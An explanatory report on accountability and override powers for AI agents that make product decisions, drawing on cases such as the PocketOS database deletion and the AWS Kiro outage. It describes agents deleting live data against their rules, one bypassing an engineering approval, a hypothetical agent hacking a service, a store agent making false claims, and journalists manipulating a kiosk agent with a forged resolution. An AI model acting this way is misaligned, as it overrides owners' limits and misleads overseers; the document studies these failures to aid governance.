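# Who can override an AI agent's product decision, and who answers for it when no human approved it

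## Agents, product decisions and the parties involved

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, such as a payment system or a code repository. Companies now let agents set prices, grant refunds, release code and change live systems, sometimes without a person approving each action. When one of these actions goes wrong, the company has to work out who could have stopped or reversed it, and who must answer for it. Managers, lawyers and software suppliers disagree about both questions.

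A marketing employee at a US consumer electronics company used AI to set and post product prices, and a mistake in the prompt put one of the company's flagship devices on sale at 85% off. More than 700 customers placed orders in the three hours before the company fixed the price, and the customer-service team spent weeks dealing with the consequences. Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, told the story to Bloomberg, and Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* repeats it without naming the company or giving a date. Teramind sells employee-monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in stories like this one. The published account also omits two important facts: whether the company required anyone to approve a price before it went live, and whether it honoured the orders. The case illustrates this kind of error but is not evidence of how often it happens.

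### What makes software an agent

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. The most useful account for questions of responsibility comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, which convened more than 20 members of the legal community in spring 2026. Their discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), identifies three features of an agent.

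Autonomy is the degree to which a system runs without human intervention between instruction and outcome. It depends partly on whether people approve the intermediate steps or only see the result. Planning is the ability to break a goal into sub-tasks, choose among courses of action and try another when the first fails. The last feature, taking action, means changing something in the world, usually through a tool, whereas an ordinary text generator only produces output for a person to act on.

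Autonomy removes the points at which a person could have approved or rejected a decision. Because the agent plans its own steps, it may take a harmful one that nobody specified or thought of, and because it can act, the error may reach customers before any employee has read it. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* points out that an agent allowed to send a reply to a customer presents a different problem from one allowed only to suggest it. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) adds that access is the practical condition behind these problems. An agent needs credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details to do anything useful, and the same access allows it to do things its owner would never have approved.

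The pricing system could act, since it posted prices. It also had considerable autonomy if nobody checked the price between the prompt and the web shop. It is unclear how much planning the system did, and it may have done very little. This hardly matters to the 700 buyers, but it matters for finding the cause, because the error could lie in the instruction the system was given or in a plan it made itself.

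### What agents now decide

A product decision is a choice that changes what customers can buy, the terms they buy it on, or how a product works. Agents now make several kinds of product decisions, though the public examples vary in quality.

Discounts and account credits are one kind of product decision. Subscribers to the satellite internet service Starlink have reported that its support system, which runs on the AI model Grok, lowered their monthly bills or credited their accounts when they asked. One claimed a 30% cut, according to Tech Times UK's *Starlink Users Turn to Elon Musk's Grok AI to Fight Rising Bills* (2026).

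The most detailed example involving prices is an experiment in which Wall Street Journal journalists ran a kiosk through an agent from the AI company Anthropic and tried to manipulate it. They persuaded it to set every price to zero, and within three weeks it had lost more than $1,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. A second agent, added as a supervisor, did not help, because the newspaper's staff forged a board resolution that both agents accepted. Some ordinary customers will also try to manipulate such agents, though they may try less hard.

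Walter also describes an employee at a major US retailer who used AI to automate customer emails. Because of an error in its instructions, the system wrongly told over 18,000 people that the retailer had cancelled their orders or was refunding them. According to Entrepreneur, this took less than six hours, and thousands of service requests followed.

In software, agents write and change the product itself. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Some of these agents can also reach live data. IMDA cites one that, despite safeguards, deleted the production database that a company's running service depended on.

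A few agents run a whole shop. At a store in San Francisco, an agent named Luna made operational decisions and produced false statements that it had signed leases and ordered products. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, lists the case in *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026).

### The parties

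The deployer is the company that uses an agent for its own purposes. Two groups inside it matter most, and several other parties are outside it.

- The product team decides what the product should do and sets the agent's goal. In the pricing case the marketing employee was doing this job, at least for prices.
- The IT organisation runs the deployer's systems. It grants the agent access to them, limits that access and can withdraw it.
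- The model developer trains the language model that does the agent's planning and selects its tools. It usually knows little about the business in which the agent will end up.
- The agent provider, which IMDA calls the system provider, builds the agent on top of the model. It writes the agent's built-in instructions, connects the tools and adds features such as approval screens and logs.
- The tool maker supplies the connections through which the agent acts, for example the interface to a payment service or a web browser. It does not control when an agent will call the tool.
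- The end user gives the agent a task and, where the design allows, watches it and approves its steps.
- The affected outsider is a customer or another business that feels the result. Outsiders can contest a decision or seek a remedy, and can do little else.

The word "developers" covers the model developer, the agent provider and the tool maker. IMDA's own list is longer, with separate entries for platforms for building agents and for software that coordinates multi-step work. The paper treats all these categories as archetypes, not strict legal definitions.

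One company can fill several of the roles. A model developer may sell a finished agent directly to consumers, which makes it the agent provider too. A retailer that builds a pricing agent in-house is both deployer and provider, so it cannot blame an outside supplier for the design. One person can also hold two roles. The marketing employee set the goal, as a product team does, and typed the prompt, as an end user does. What each party controls is therefore a better guide to responsibility than job titles or company names.

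Early advice differs slightly on how a company deploying AI should divide responsibility internally. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025), Nathan Olson, a senior manager at the advisory firm Baker Tilly, says the business side should be accountable for the AI's output and for reviewing it, while IT owns the safe use of the tools and legal and risk teams make sure everyone follows the rules. Singapore's official guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends that companies allocate responsibility among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and by contract with outside parties, according to a summary on Mondaq.

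### Four meanings of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things, and the pricing case has a different answer for each of them.

When an employee writes a prompt and an AI system sets a price and posts it, knowing who or what performed each step doesn't settle who must answer for the result.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences, whoever did the task. Software cannot carry this duty, because it has no job to lose and no money to repay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'*, takes his title from a report by Accenture and the Wharton School. It means that a company can multiply the work its agents do without multiplying the people who can answer for it. Talking about agents as if they were people obscures this. In research led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, one manager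 spoke of an agent named Kevin and asked why Kevin had made a mistake. According to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), the researchers replied that the people who deployed Kevin were responsible for the mistake.

Donna Wilczek, the chief product and technology officer of the software company Basware, told ITPro that accountability belongs to whoever owns the process, not whoever was closest to the mistake. By her rule, the executive who approved the agent's role answers for that design, and employees answer only for decisions they were actually able to make. In the case of the 85% discount, the owner of the pricing process would be the first to answer for it, not the customer-service team that did weeks of the repair work.

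A person can be accountable for an agent's decision without being morally to blame for it. Blame depends on what they knew, what they could control and what others could fairly expect of them. Management guidance now commonly tells companies to name a human owner for every agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) objects that this owner may have signed off on a system they did not design, could not fully inspect and had little power to stop. Companies should still name an owner, because somebody must have the duty to explain what went wrong and repair it, but being the owner does not prove that a person did wrong. In the pricing case, the employee made a slip of a kind that everyone makes. If somebody else connected the prompt to the live shop with no minimum price, that person may deserve more of the blame, though Walter's account gives no detail on this.

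Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation for harm or to bear punishment for it. The Singapore group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons, so any liability must fall on a human being or a company. Some laws impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Contract law determines whether the electronics company owed 700 people a device at 15% of its price, and a court could settle that without deciding whether anyone had behaved badly. On 1 October 2026 the US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which according to Dickinson Wright could expose those who build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack into other systems.

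Confusion among these meanings may partly explain the results of a survey in which Wharton researchers asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a consequential AI error. About a quarter chose the employee using the tool, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Some of this is surely real disagreement, but a respondent thinking of who made the error and one thinking of who has to fix it could give different answers without contradicting each other.

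### Three situations in which no human approved

The phrase "no human approved it" can also describe several different situations. An agent's access, meaning what the company's systems let it do, often differs from its authority, meaning what the company has decided it may do. Separating the two helps tell these situations apart.

In many cases the company had given standing permission for a class of actions, so a person made a general decision in advance and no single action needed approval. IMDA describes agents that buy goods for a company while people review the purchases once a week. Coding tools use standing permissions too. The toolmaker Cursor says that many of its agent's commands are on allowlists (lists of commands that may run without a check) or run in a sealed-off environment, so its automated reviewer examines only a small share of actions. Users also widen the permission as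 they gain experience. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that new users of the company's coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

A different failure occurs when policy required approval and nothing enforced it. An approval gate is a technical check that holds an action until a named person accepts it. An instruction in a staff handbook or a prompt cannot hold an action, and a model can weigh an instruction in its prompt against its goal. The Singapore group's main hypothetical illustrates this gap. With every new task, Alice tells her personal-assistant agent to ask her before it buys anything or touches sensitive data that she has not already authorised. One night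 it has to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, but the cloud service holding her details is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the service and exposes other people's documents. In its written reasoning, it notes that this is a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice, that she is asleep, and that the class may soon be full.

Surveys of company policy do not measure how common this gap is. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, reports that 48% of managers in the Wharton study said they let AI do work but require a person's approval before it takes effect. Another 35% use AI only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. These figures do not show how many of the 48% have a gate as well as a rule. Anthropic's data cover actual use. According to the software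 vendor Cosmic, 73% of tool calls in that data, the single actions an agent takes through a tool, appear to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appear irreversible. A human "in the loop" need not have approved the particular action, so the 73% figure does not measure how common gates are either.

Finally, the agent may have gone beyond its authority. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* relays a Reddit post by a small-business owner in the UK, who wrote that a customer had talked his shop's chatbot into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and then placed an order of more than £8,000. The owner said that he had never authorised the offer and that the customer had threatened to take him to the small claims court if he cancelled. Nobody appears to have verified the post, but if it is accurate, the chatbot was able to offer a discount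 it had no authority to give.

A single incident can belong under two of these descriptions. Alice's agent ignored an approval rule that nothing enforced, and it also broke into a server without her permission. A real case shared by a member of the Singapore group is harder to place. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's code, but the head of engineering, who was supposed to authorise every such change, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval constraint and released the fix. If the constraint was only an instruction, the company had not enforced its own rule. If it was a working technical check, the agent defeated a control that the company had reasonably relied on, and attention shifts to how the agent was able to do so and who had tested it.

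The 85% discount could fall into either of two categories. If marketing staff were allowed to publish prices through the system, the price went out under a standing permission, which somebody had granted without setting a minimum price. If company policy required a second person to approve prices, whoever connected the system to the shop without an approval step is more at fault. The least likely explanation is that the agent exceeded its authority, because Walter traces the error to the prompt, which the system seems to have followed.

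## How an agent comes to act without approval

An AI agent's action usually reaches customers in six steps. Somebody gives the agent a goal, the model makes a plan, the agent picks a tool, software checks whether the action is allowed, a system carries it out, and customers feel the effect. Even when nobody approves the particular action, each step is shaped by choices people made earlier, often at different companies.

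Public accounts rarely show every step that led an agent to act without approval, but they do in the case of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups that PocketOS kept with the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Railway published its own account a few days later. Crane and Railway both had reasons to blame somebody else, but they agree on most of the facts.

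### The path of one deletion

Somebody at PocketOS gave the agent a harmless, routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the product. Crane does not name this person or quote the instruction, but he and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agree that nobody asked for a deletion.

The trouble began when the agent found login details that did not match and made a plan to fix them that included deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Three companies had influenced how the agent would plan: Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had written the built-in instructions that accompany every task, and PocketOS had chosen the model and added its own safety rules. According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and his company's rules warned against destructive actions that the user had not requested.

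Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied with a list of the rules it had broken and a claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an error without a reliable record of the cause. Abdelwahab writes, more generally, that an agent works from an interpretation of its task and that this interpretation can drift. A human engineer knows that "production" means the system customers depend on, but an agent may mistake one system for another.

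To carry out the plan, the agent used Railway's API, which lets programs send commands to the service. The API requires a token, which works like a password for programs. PocketOS had created one for adding and removing web domains, and had stored it where the agent could read it. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes Crane as saying that Railway never warned him the token could also delete live data, and that he would not have stored it had he known. PocketOS's decision to store the token there gave the agent access, but by Crane's account the company did not know how much.

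A command like this can face two permission checks. The agent's software may require the user's approval, and the system that receives the command checks whether the token covers it. Users have a good deal of control over the first check. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, lets users decide when it must ask permission. Crane says that Cursor's advertised protections failed, but not which approval settings PocketOS had switched on, so it is unclear whether the agent's software could have paused the command for approval.

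The command passed Railway's check because the token was genuine and covered everything in the PocketOS account, including deletion. Railway's software could confirm that the agent had access, but it could not tell whether anyone at PocketOS had authorised the agent to delete a database.

Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it, whereas a person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to change their mind. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated release scripts had long relied on the API to execute commands exactly as given. That design was reasonable for scripts, which programmers write in advance and run repeatedly, but it left no way to reverse a mistake by an agent that decided each step as it went.

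The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that could no longer find their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the data, so every reservation and new customer since then was missing. The rental firms had no say in the choices that led to this. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He expected the mismatch between billing records and restored accounts to take weeks to clear up.

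### What Crane and Railway blamed

Railway recovered the data, and Crane reported this on 27 April, but accounts conflict on whether the recovery was complete. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got everything back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. That gap matches the age of the copy PocketOS had first restored, so the article may be describing the position before the recovery.

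Crane blamed both suppliers, but he criticized Railway more harshly because its design affected every customer with live data on the platform. He objected that one command could destroy a volume without confirmation, that a token created for web domains could issue that command, and that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the original data. He said that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He criticized Cursor for advertising guardrails against destructive actions while relying on written instructions that a model could fail to follow. He left Anthropic's share of responsibility for a later article and said he had contacted lawyers.

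Abdelwahab, responding for Railway, concedes that the process for creating a token did not make clear how much the token could access, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. He disagrees with Crane about the backups. He says the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

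The two men also disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane says every token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in one workspace or one project, and says PocketOS had the broadest kind. But these options mostly limit where a token works. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one, apart from a login system for third-party apps. A project token for the live product might still have been able to delete its database.

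Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes part of the cause to the deployer's decision to give an AI agent access to production code. This is fair in that PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could reach it. But Crane says he did not know what the token could do, so it would be less fair to suggest that somebody weighed the risk and accepted it.

Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and The Deep Dive also found no public statement from them. There is therefore no explanation from either company of why the agent's instructions failed or what approval step Cursor's software would normally have imposed.

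### Inherited permissions and the AWS outage

The PocketOS agent used a token that somebody had made for another job. An agent can also work under an employee's account and inherit that employee's permissions. This is convenient because nobody has to decide what access the agent itself needs. However, the company gave those permissions to a person, probably assuming that this person would know a live system from a test copy and ask a colleague before doing anything drastic.

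Inherited permissions are central to the dispute over a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's account of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which is the set-up of systems a service runs on. A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours.

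The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers in this case did not need that approval. One senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the resulting outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

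Amazon replied with an unusually combative public statement that attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson told The Decoder that the region was one of two in mainland China.

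These accounts differ mainly about what to call the cause. In its statement, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length or address the report that Kiro deleted an environment. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role, or set of permissions, broader than expected. The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do. Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked this time. If it did and the engineer accepted, a human approved the action, but if someone had turned off that request, Kiro was acting on a standing permission.

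Amazon's best argument is that the permissions would have been dangerous for anyone to have, so the remedy is to correct them. This is a good argument for the remedy, but it does not show that the agent played no part. A person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but might well have chosen a less drastic repair. It is also strange to call the incident "user error" when the role had unexpectedly broad permissions, unless the engineer had set it up personally. Otherwise the mistake belongs at least partly to whoever in the IT organisation granted the access, and Amazon has not said who did.

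The company also had commercial reasons to defend Kiro. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells agentic tools to its cloud customers as well as using them itself, so it was both the agent's provider and its deployer. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, management had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was closely tracking adoption. These interests don't establish whether Amazon's account of the outage is wrong.

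After the outage, AWS added staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live production systems. The Decoder thinks these measures fit poorly with the claim of user error. They are consistent with that claim if the error concerned access, but they suggest that AWS saw a weakness in its own process as well as in one engineer's work. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. What the peer reviews also matters, because someone who approves access to a live system has not necessarily approved each deletion that follows.

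The Financial Times' sources also described a separate incident involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### The dispute over the retail outages of March 2026

A few weeks later, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in a single week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a six-hour incident in which shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. The Financial Times reported that a document prepared for an internal meeting had listed changes made with generative AI as one factor in a longer run of incidents. Somebody removed that reference before the meeting, according to the newspaper, which said it had seen both versions.

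It also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the systems behind Amazon's online shop, had written to staff about extra safeguards, including a new rule that a more senior engineer would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, asked Amazon about this, and the company denied that these engineers needed this sign-off. In its second public statement, on 11 March, Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

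Amazon nevertheless appears to have tightened approval more generally. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. Engineers changing these systems had to get two people to review their work and had to record the change in an approval tool. Treadwell's document called this "controlled friction".

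Amazon's denial and the account of the reset could both be accurate, because a rule for every change to a critical system covers AI-assisted changes without singling out engineers who use AI. The reported sign-off for junior engineers is harder to reconcile with Amazon's position. Perhaps Treadwell proposed something that never took effect, but neither Amazon's statement nor the news reports establish this.

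Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintained that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. Calling the cause unrelated to AI seems too strong, since by Amazon's own account the wrong advice came from an AI tool. But the incident differs from the December outage as the Financial Times described it, because here an engineer acted on the AI's advice, rather than the AI acting on the live system itself.

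This was probably the disruption of 2 March, which NDTV says Amazon's tool Q helped to trigger and which led to about 120,000 lost orders. The same documents reportedly put the loss on 5 March far higher, at 6.3 million orders. Somebody released a change that day without the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV does not connect this change with AI. If the figures are right, the week's largest loss of orders happened because the release system did not enforce a required approval. An agent with the same access could also have released a change without approval.

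### Which single change would have prevented the harm

At PocketOS, several parties could have prevented the loss by changing one thing.

- PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. The deletion would then have failed, but the company would have needed to know that a token for web domains was dangerous.
- Railway could have offered a token that worked only for domains, and made it the obvious choice. This would have stopped the deletion whatever the model planned.
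- Cursor could have held every command that might destroy live data until a person accepted it. This would have worked only if the software recognised the command as destructive and the person refused it.
- Anthropic could have trained a model less likely to plan such a deletion. That would have lowered the risk without removing it, and Crane says he was already using the company's most capable model.

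Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has the strongest case of the changes. The command would still have gone through, and PocketOS might still have had a short interruption. But Crane says he contacted Railway within ten minutes, so somebody could have reversed the deletion long before the rental firms opened on Saturday. The delay also protects against careless employees and faulty scripts, and nobody has to predict what an agent will do. Railway already had it on its website and extended it to the API within days, which suggests that it was not especially hard to build. A separate, recent backup at PocketOS would also have reduced the damage, though customers would have lost any data added since the last copy.

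Another deletion implicates the user more directly. Nolan reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when a setup mistake on his new laptop left the automation unable to tell the live site from duplicates. It erased the live site and a database holding years of course data, which Grigorev recovered with help from AWS support. He later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent, and that by letting it both make and execute the changes he had removed the checks that should have prevented the loss. Because he was the product team, the IT organisation and the end user, he could have kept an approval step in place himself, and he accepted responsibility.

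The best single change to prevent the AWS outage would have been narrower permissions for the engineer's account. If that account could not have deleted the environment, Kiro could not have inherited the permission to delete it. This is true under both Amazon's explanation and the Financial Times'. A mandatory second approval might also have prevented the outage, but only if the reviewer saw the planned deletion and understood what else it would take down. The people at AWS who set permissions and approval rules could have made either change, but the engineer who gave Kiro the task may not have had the authority to do so.

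## Who can block, stop or reverse a decision

Overriding an agent can mean blocking its action in advance, stopping it while it works, reversing what it has done, or withdrawing its authority to do more. One person rarely holds all four powers. At PocketOS, Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but only Railway could restore the data. At the electronics company, anyone who could change the price in the shop could end the 85% discount, but correcting the price did not cancel the 700 orders customers had already placed.

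Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* advises companies to decide before launch which actions may run automatically, which need approval, and which need escalation, override rights or an emergency stop. To decide this, a company needs to know how each control works and when it fails.

### Blocking an action in advance

At an approval gate for refunds, the reviewer might see the customer's name, the amount and the agent's reason, and the refund isn't sent to the payment system until the reviewer approves it. The product owner, the person in the product team who answers for the process, usually decides which actions need a gate, and the IT organisation builds it. ITWeb, a South African technology publication, warns that approval can become a routine click unless the reviewer sees the proposed action, the evidence and any relevant exceptions. Even well-informed reviewers miss mistakes,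 and a gate delays good decisions as well as bad ones. A retailer whose agent changes thousands of prices a day could not have a person approve each one.

Spending and price limits work even when no one is monitoring the agent. The shop system rejects any price below a floor, or the payment system rejects any refund above a set amount. But a limit on each action is not enough. With a limit of $50 per refund, an agent can still lose $100,000 in a day by paying 2,000 unjustified refunds of $50 each. ITWeb therefore recommends controls on cumulative activity too. The total has to include every agent that can reach the payment system, because three agents with separate daily limits of $10,000 can together pay out $30,000 a day.

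A limit protects the company only if the shop, payment service or cloud platform that carries out the agent's commands enforces it. ITWeb notes that telling an agent to respect a spending limit offers little protection if the payment system lets it spend more. The model may not follow the instruction, and the instruction itself can be wrong. In the discount case, the error was in the prompt, and a minimum price typed there could have been wrong too. A prompt also governs only one agent, while a minimum price set in the shop system applies to other agents, scripts and employees who enter prices by hand.

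However, a connected system usually receives a command without the reasons for it. ITWeb gives the example of an agent that refunds a purchase outside the refund window, for an item the customer never returned. A limit on the refund amount would probably not have caught this. The payment system would have needed the purchase date and a record of the return, and somebody would have had to supply both before launch. Limits also block legitimate decisions, such as a clearance sale below the usual price floor. Somebody must therefore be able to change them, but the floor offers very little protection if the agent's own account can do so.

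Companies want automatic blocking. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in governing AI, and 80.2% rated safeguards that block agents when they violate policy as critical or highly critical. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The survey measured demand for these safeguards, not whether they work.

### Stopping an agent while it works

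Shutting down the program that runs an agent stops everything the agent does. A feature switch is more precise, because it turns one function on or off without a new software release. For example, staff can halt automatic price changes while the shop stays open and the agent keeps answering questions. The IT employees on call for urgent problems usually control both. A company can also set an automatic stop that triggers when, for example, refunds in one hour reach five times the normal number. An automatic stop acts faster than a person, but it will miss a slow error and may shut the agent down on a busy day when nothing is wrong.

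A way to stop an agent is useless if nobody knows who can use it. Elsayed and Jones also interviewed ten practitioners and domain experts, and found a fear of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to switch them off. One practitioner asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, possibly at a different company, and stopping the first agent doesn't necessarily stop the second.

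An abrupt stop can also cause damage. If staff shut down an agent after it has charged a customer's card but before it has created the order, the customer has paid for nothing. A well-designed stop prevents new tasks from starting and either completes or cancels the transaction in progress. Designing this takes work before launch, and if a company skips it, on-call staff may hesitate to stop the agent.

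### Reversing what an agent has done

Rollback restores an earlier version of software, settings or data. It works best for code, because the previous version usually still exists and engineers can restore it within minutes. Rolling back a database is riskier because it also removes every legitimate change made after the backup, as happened to PocketOS's rental firms.

A compensating transaction leaves the original action on record and adds a new one to offset it. If an agent refunds $80 by mistake, the company can charge the customer $80 again, provided it has the right to. Finance staff often prefer this to deleting the original entry because the books then show both the mistake and the correction. IT can usually roll back a change without asking anyone outside the company, but a compensating transaction may require the finance team and a bank to act and the customer to consent.

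Some effects are impossible to reverse. The US retailer whose system sent false cancellation notices to over 18,000 people could send a correction, but a customer who had already bought a replacement elsewhere would have spent the money. A company may also lack the legal right to cancel an order it has accepted at the wrong price. Elsayed and Jones write that the fear of agents without a clear owner is greater when a failing agent has "write access", the ability to change data or settings, because it can then do harm that nobody can roll back. The company needs a way to block such actions in advance or a delay before they take effect, like the 48 hours that Railway now allows before a deletion.

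### Withdrawing authority

Stopping an agent leaves its access in place, so it can act again if a person or an automatic schedule restarts it. To withdraw its authority, the product owner ends the agent's permission to do the job, and IT or the security team revokes its credentials (the tokens and accounts it uses to reach other systems). The agent may still run without working credentials, but a payment system, for example, will reject its commands.

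Revoking an agent's access is simple when the agent has its own credentials, but revoking shared credentials also affects everything else that uses them. If PocketOS had revoked its token while the agent was working, it would have blocked the agent but also broken anything else that used the token to manage web domains. Similarly, cutting off an agent that works under an employee's account may lock out the employee, who may be the person trying to repair the damage.

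Elsayed and Jones describe a further problem with inherited permissions. One of their interviewees, a governance professional in healthcare, explained that if a colleague with access to patient data builds an agent and shares it, people without that access can reach the data through the agent. Withdrawing one person's access would then not be enough, because that person might still reach the data through someone else's agent. Nearly all the interviewees said that companies should begin with an inventory of their agents and who owns each one. This seems right, since a company can't revoke the credentials of an agent it doesn't know about.

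### Who holds each power

Companies divide these powers in different ways, but the usual arrangement is roughly as follows.

| Party | What it can usually do | Where this falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Set approval rules and limits, end the agent's job | Often cannot switch the agent off personally |
| IT on-call staff | Stop the agent, turn off a feature, roll back a change | May not know whether a strange price is a mistake |
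| Security team | Revoke credentials, isolate a system | Usually watches for intruders, not for bad discounts |
| Supplier | Suspend its service, restore data it stores | Knows little about the deployer's business |
| Affected customer | Complain, contest a decision, refuse an offer | Cannot stop the agent |
| Regulator | Investigate, order changes, impose penalties | Usually acts after the harm |

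The people who recognise a bad decision often cannot stop it. A marketing manager would know at once that 85% off a flagship device was wrong, but might have no way to suspend the agent. An on-call engineer could suspend it, but might take the price for a promotion. Customer-service staff may hear about the problem before either of them. ITWeb describes how each team can do its job properly while a decision goes unchecked, because the technology team assumes that the business approved the agent's behaviour and the business assumes that the technology prevents bad actions. It suggests walking through a failure before launch and asking who would investigate, who would authorise the remedy and who could suspend the agent.

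Suppliers can have the strongest technical powers over an agent but the least knowledge of what its decisions mean. A supplier that suspends an agent for security reasons may leave a shop without prices or customer service, and the deployer may be unable to turn the service back on. The deployer therefore needs a manual way to keep working, even if it trusts the supplier's judgement.

### What delay costs

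For an agent that repeats the same mistake, a simple formula gives the cost of a slow override:

loss = decisions per hour × loss per decision × hours to detect, decide and act

In the discount case, the relevant decisions are the orders the shop accepted at the wrong price, because the price itself changed only once. Customers placed about 700 orders in three hours, or roughly 233 an hour. Assuming the company lost $500 on each order, it lost $350,000 in total. If orders arrived at a steady rate, stopping the sales after 15 minutes would have limited the loss to about 58 orders, or $29,000. But orders may have started slowly and sped up as people shared the bargain, in which case an early stop would have saved even more.

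A company can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Walter's account doesn't break down the three hours, but suppose the company took two and a half hours to notice the price, 20 minutes to decide what to do and 10 minutes to change it. Halving the time to decide and act would save 15 minutes, or about $29,000. Halving the time to notice the price would save 75 minutes, or about $146,000. In that case, an alert for unusually low prices would be worth much more than a faster switch.

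A high enough price floor in the shop system would have prevented the loss, because the shop would have rejected the price before anyone could order. A floor that allowed discounts of up to 30% would have stopped the 85% discount but not a mistaken discount of 25%, so the company would still need to monitor for smaller errors.

The formula leaves out some consequences, such as the weeks of customer-service work that followed. It also doesn't help when a single action does all the damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so no on-call engineer could have stopped it.

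### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

A good general rule is to let many people stop an agent but only a few restart it. On-call staff, security staff, customer-service managers and the product owner could all be allowed to stop a pricing agent without asking permission. Restarting it would require both the product owner, to judge whether its decisions are acceptable again, and someone from IT, to confirm that the cause of the problem is fixed.

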